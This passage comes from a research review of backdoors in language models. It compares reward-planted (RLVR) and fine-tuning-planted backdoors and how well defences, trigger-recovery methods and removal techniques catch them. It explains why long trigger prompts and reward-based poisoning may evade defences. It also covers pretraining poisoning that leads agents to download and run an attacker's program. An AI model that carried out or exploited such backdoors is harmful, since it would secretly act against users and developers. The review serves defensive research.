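| RLVR, 200 tasks | 68.9 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 61.0 |

CleanGen and CROW removed most of the SFT backdoors but little of the RLVR one. The SFT backdoor with 50 examples is the fairest comparison, because without a defence it was about as strong as the RLVR backdoor. CROW reduced it almost to the untrained model's rate but left the RLVR backdoor at 61.0%.

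Guo and colleagues don't report how the defences affected the model's accuracy, which matters especially for CleanGen. A developer who ran the RLVR training could use the version saved just before training as CleanGen's comparison model. But the training also makes useful new reasoning more likely, and CleanGen might replace some of that reasoning along with the backdoored output.

### Whether reward changes a model more deeply

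Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the training method. They think reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do, whereas SFT creates a shallow association between trigger and response, which a defence can find and remove. They report no measurements of weights or internal states to confirm this, and the results for prompt-based defences don't support it. A deeper change would be expected to resist these defences better too, but RPO weakened the RLVR backdoor slightly more than the 50-example SFT backdoor (7.4 points against 5.4), while Self-Reminder weakened it slightly less (12.4 against 13.9).

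The SFT backdoor uses an invented word as its trigger, while the RLVR backdoor uses a long prompt. This difference is an alternative explanation, because it could affect both CleanGen and CROW.

CleanGen works only if the second model gives the harmful answer a very low probability. The SFT backdoor's trigger is an invented word that means nothing to that model, so the model might give the start of a harmful answer a probability of 0.1%. If the suspect model gives it 90%, the ratio is 900. The other backdoor's trigger, however, is a long prompt that can weaken refusals even in a clean model. If it raised the second model's probability to 5% and the suspect model's were still 90%, the ratio would be only 18. At a threshold of 20, CleanGen would catch the SFT backdoor and miss the other one, even if both had changed the suspect model equally deeply.

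CROW may have a similar limitation. When the trigger is one odd word, it changes the input only slightly, and the model has to amplify that change a lot to alter a whole answer. A long trigger prompt changes the input so much that the backdoor may need no amplification, in which case CROW's training against small distortions would miss it.

Guo and colleagues' other explanation fits this account better. They suggest that the unrelated text at the start of the answer gets around the model's safety training. That text comes from the prompt, and answers from an SFT backdoor with the same trigger would presumably start with it too.

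The training set-up also differed, in that SFT changed only a small set of added weights, which may be easier to counteract. To separate these causes, one could plant an SFT backdoor with the long trigger and apply CleanGen and CROW to it. If its ASR stayed near 60%, the trigger would explain most of the gap. The opposite test could use the model that Khursheed and colleagues trained to respond to one short paragraph, since its backdoor came from reward and its trigger had no measurable effect before training.

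### A long trigger is easier to notice

The RLVR backdoor's long trigger may protect it from these defences, but Guo and colleagues concede that it also makes the backdoor easier to detect. The sample poisoned prompts they publish open with the same rules and worked examples. If all 200 do, a simple search for repeated passages would find them, whereas a single odd word among ten thousand tasks could easily go unnoticed. An attacker could vary the wording, but each prompt would still need to set out rules about refusing, which don't belong in a maths problem.

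Once the model is in use, a provider can likewise screen incoming prompts for attempts to set such rules without knowing the exact trigger. But if the trigger is an invented word, the provider has nothing to look for until someone finds it.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to state their own triggers. The model receives a harmful request and writes a guess at the trigger that would make it comply. The researchers attach the guess to ten harmful requests, send them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and have a judge count the harmful answers. If *S* is the share of successes and *L* a score for the length of the guess, the reward is

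*R* = (*S* + *S* × *L*) / 2

*L* is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and is close to zero beyond 30.

The defender faces the same obstacle as an RLVR attacker, because the reward can strengthen a correct guess only after the model has made one. Shen and colleagues therefore first train the poisoned model on its own training data in reverse, so that it learns to reconstruct the prompt containing the trigger from a harmful response. They also store promising guesses and mix them into later groups of rollouts. In one run without this store, the model guessed the correct trigger 13 times, but too rarely to settle on it.

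Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before the reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses had almost no overlap with the real trigger, at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards the overlap was between 0.54 and 1. They then retrained the poisoned models to respond safely to requests containing the guessed triggers. The attack success rate fell from between 54% and 100% to about 5% or less, apparently measured with one attempt per request. The retraining also made some models refuse more requests needlessly, lowering their XSTest scores by up to 16 points.

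All five backdoors were planted through SFT. The method would need changes for a backdoor planted through reward, because the reverse training uses the responses in the poisoned dataset and an RLVR dataset contains none. A developer could use saved rollouts instead, but anyone who still has the prompts can simply read the trigger in them.

The length score is also a problem because a trigger of several hundred tokens that worked every time would earn a reward of only 0.5, and the store accepts only guesses above 0.5. A defender could drop the length score, but the model would still have to write something close to the long prompt by itself.

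Shen and colleagues also tested BEAT, a defence that doesn't need to know the trigger. It attaches each prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and checks whether the model refuses less often. BEAT was right every time for a jailbreak backdoor with a one-word trigger and 92.5% of the time for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but it did no better than chance on the other three backdoors. BEAT seems worth trying against the Asymmetric Chain Backdoor, because that is also a jailbreak and BEAT doesn't depend on the length of the trigger.

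### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to compare methods of finding triggers. The training they describe pairs each triggered prompt with a response to imitate, so none of these backdoors seems to come from reward either.

In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues consider a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. They argue that the defender must know the behaviour because countless harmless inputs, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, also switch a model's behaviour. A developer who ran the RLVR training would be in a better position because they would still have the tasks and the earlier version of the model.

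The simplest method is to try many tokens one by one. Hughes and colleagues attached each of about 24,000 candidates to some 150 prompts, producing 3.6 million answers per model. They then ranked the candidates by ASR and report that this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had included the real trigger among the candidates, so the result shows only that a trigger stands out once someone tries it. A defender can try every token individually in a vocabulary of 150,000, but that vocabulary has over 22 billion possible pairs, and no list could cover prompts of several hundred tokens.

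Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger always produced an ordinary jailbreak instead. The LessWrong post describes a more elaborate score, which measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. Combined with a measure of refusal, this score recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

The poisoning also made many models easy to jailbreak with unrelated tokens, which may be more useful to a defender. As a result, one model's real trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. Hughes and colleagues consider this vulnerability a warning sign even when the trigger stays hidden, though they regard their SFT backdoors as cruder than a realistic attack. Guo and colleagues' poisoned models might have the same weakness, and one could check by attaching random tokens to harmful requests.

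### Triggers the model never learned to write

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner extracts memorised pieces of poisoned training examples from the model, looks for text that recurs in them, and ranks these candidate triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention. In a test with insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. It may miss triggers that vary in wording or depend on context.

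*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

A backdoor from RLVR may leave even less to find. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model writes, not those in the prompt, so it never directly trains the model to reproduce the trigger. SFT often leaves out the prompt too, so the difference between RLVR and SFT may be small. The Asymmetric Chain Backdoor could be an exception, because its trigger makes the model write about the rule at the start of an answer, and the reward reinforces that text along with the rest of the answer.

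A defender can also watch for the harmful behaviour itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations to detect when a "sleeper agent" is about to misbehave. They separated these cases from normal ones almost perfectly, even when they were built from examples without the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove an unknown backdoor from a tool-using agent by planting a second one. The defender chooses the second backdoor's trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

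Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In most of the others, the original still worked at least partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's harmful action. Unlearning the second backdoor then reduced the original's ASR to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, apparently measured with one attempt per request. The method worked less well when the attacker had planted several backdoors together. Even after successful removal, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's middle layers.

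The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. A defender facing the Asymmetric Chain Backdoor might therefore choose a second trigger that also consists of long instructions. Huang and colleagues did not test triggers of that kind, and all of their backdoors were planted by fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations. *BackFlush* (2026), another removal method, includes manipulated human feedback among possible attacks but also tests only backdoors planted through SFT.

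### Survival through later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor by accident. They trained agents of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. The poisoned documents stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The researchers then applied clean SFT, clean preference training and finally GRPO on clean command-line tasks.

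The table shows the results for the largest model. A request counts as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the harmful command.

| Trigger | After SFT | After preference training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing a company's name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of symbols | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor clearly survived, but allowing 32 attempts can hide a large decline. If the chance of success per attempt fell from 20% to 10% on every request, the rate over 32 attempts would drop only from 99.9% to 96.6%. The rare string's rate was low enough to show a decline, and it fell by about a fifth between SFT and GRPO.

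This backdoor was planted through documents, so the experiment doesn't show how long one planted through reward would last. As in *Kerkoporta*, the clean GRPO tasks probably did little to weaken it because they never contained the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues found that safety training can weaken a jailbreak backdoor more.

However, an RLVR backdoor may not have to survive much further training. Hu and colleagues follow the order of the published recipe for OLMo 3, an open model, in which RLVR is the last stage. An attacker who poisons that stage can affect the model after its safety training has ended.

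### What a lack of known cases would mean

A published model could carry a backdoor from poisoned reward tasks for years without anyone noticing, because ordinary prompts would not contain the trigger. A lack of reported cases would therefore be only weak evidence that no attack had taken place. Searching public RLVR datasets would give stronger evidence, since the poisoned tasks have to contain the trigger, and in Guo and colleagues' attack they also contain harmful requests. But the search would not cover datasets that developers keep private.
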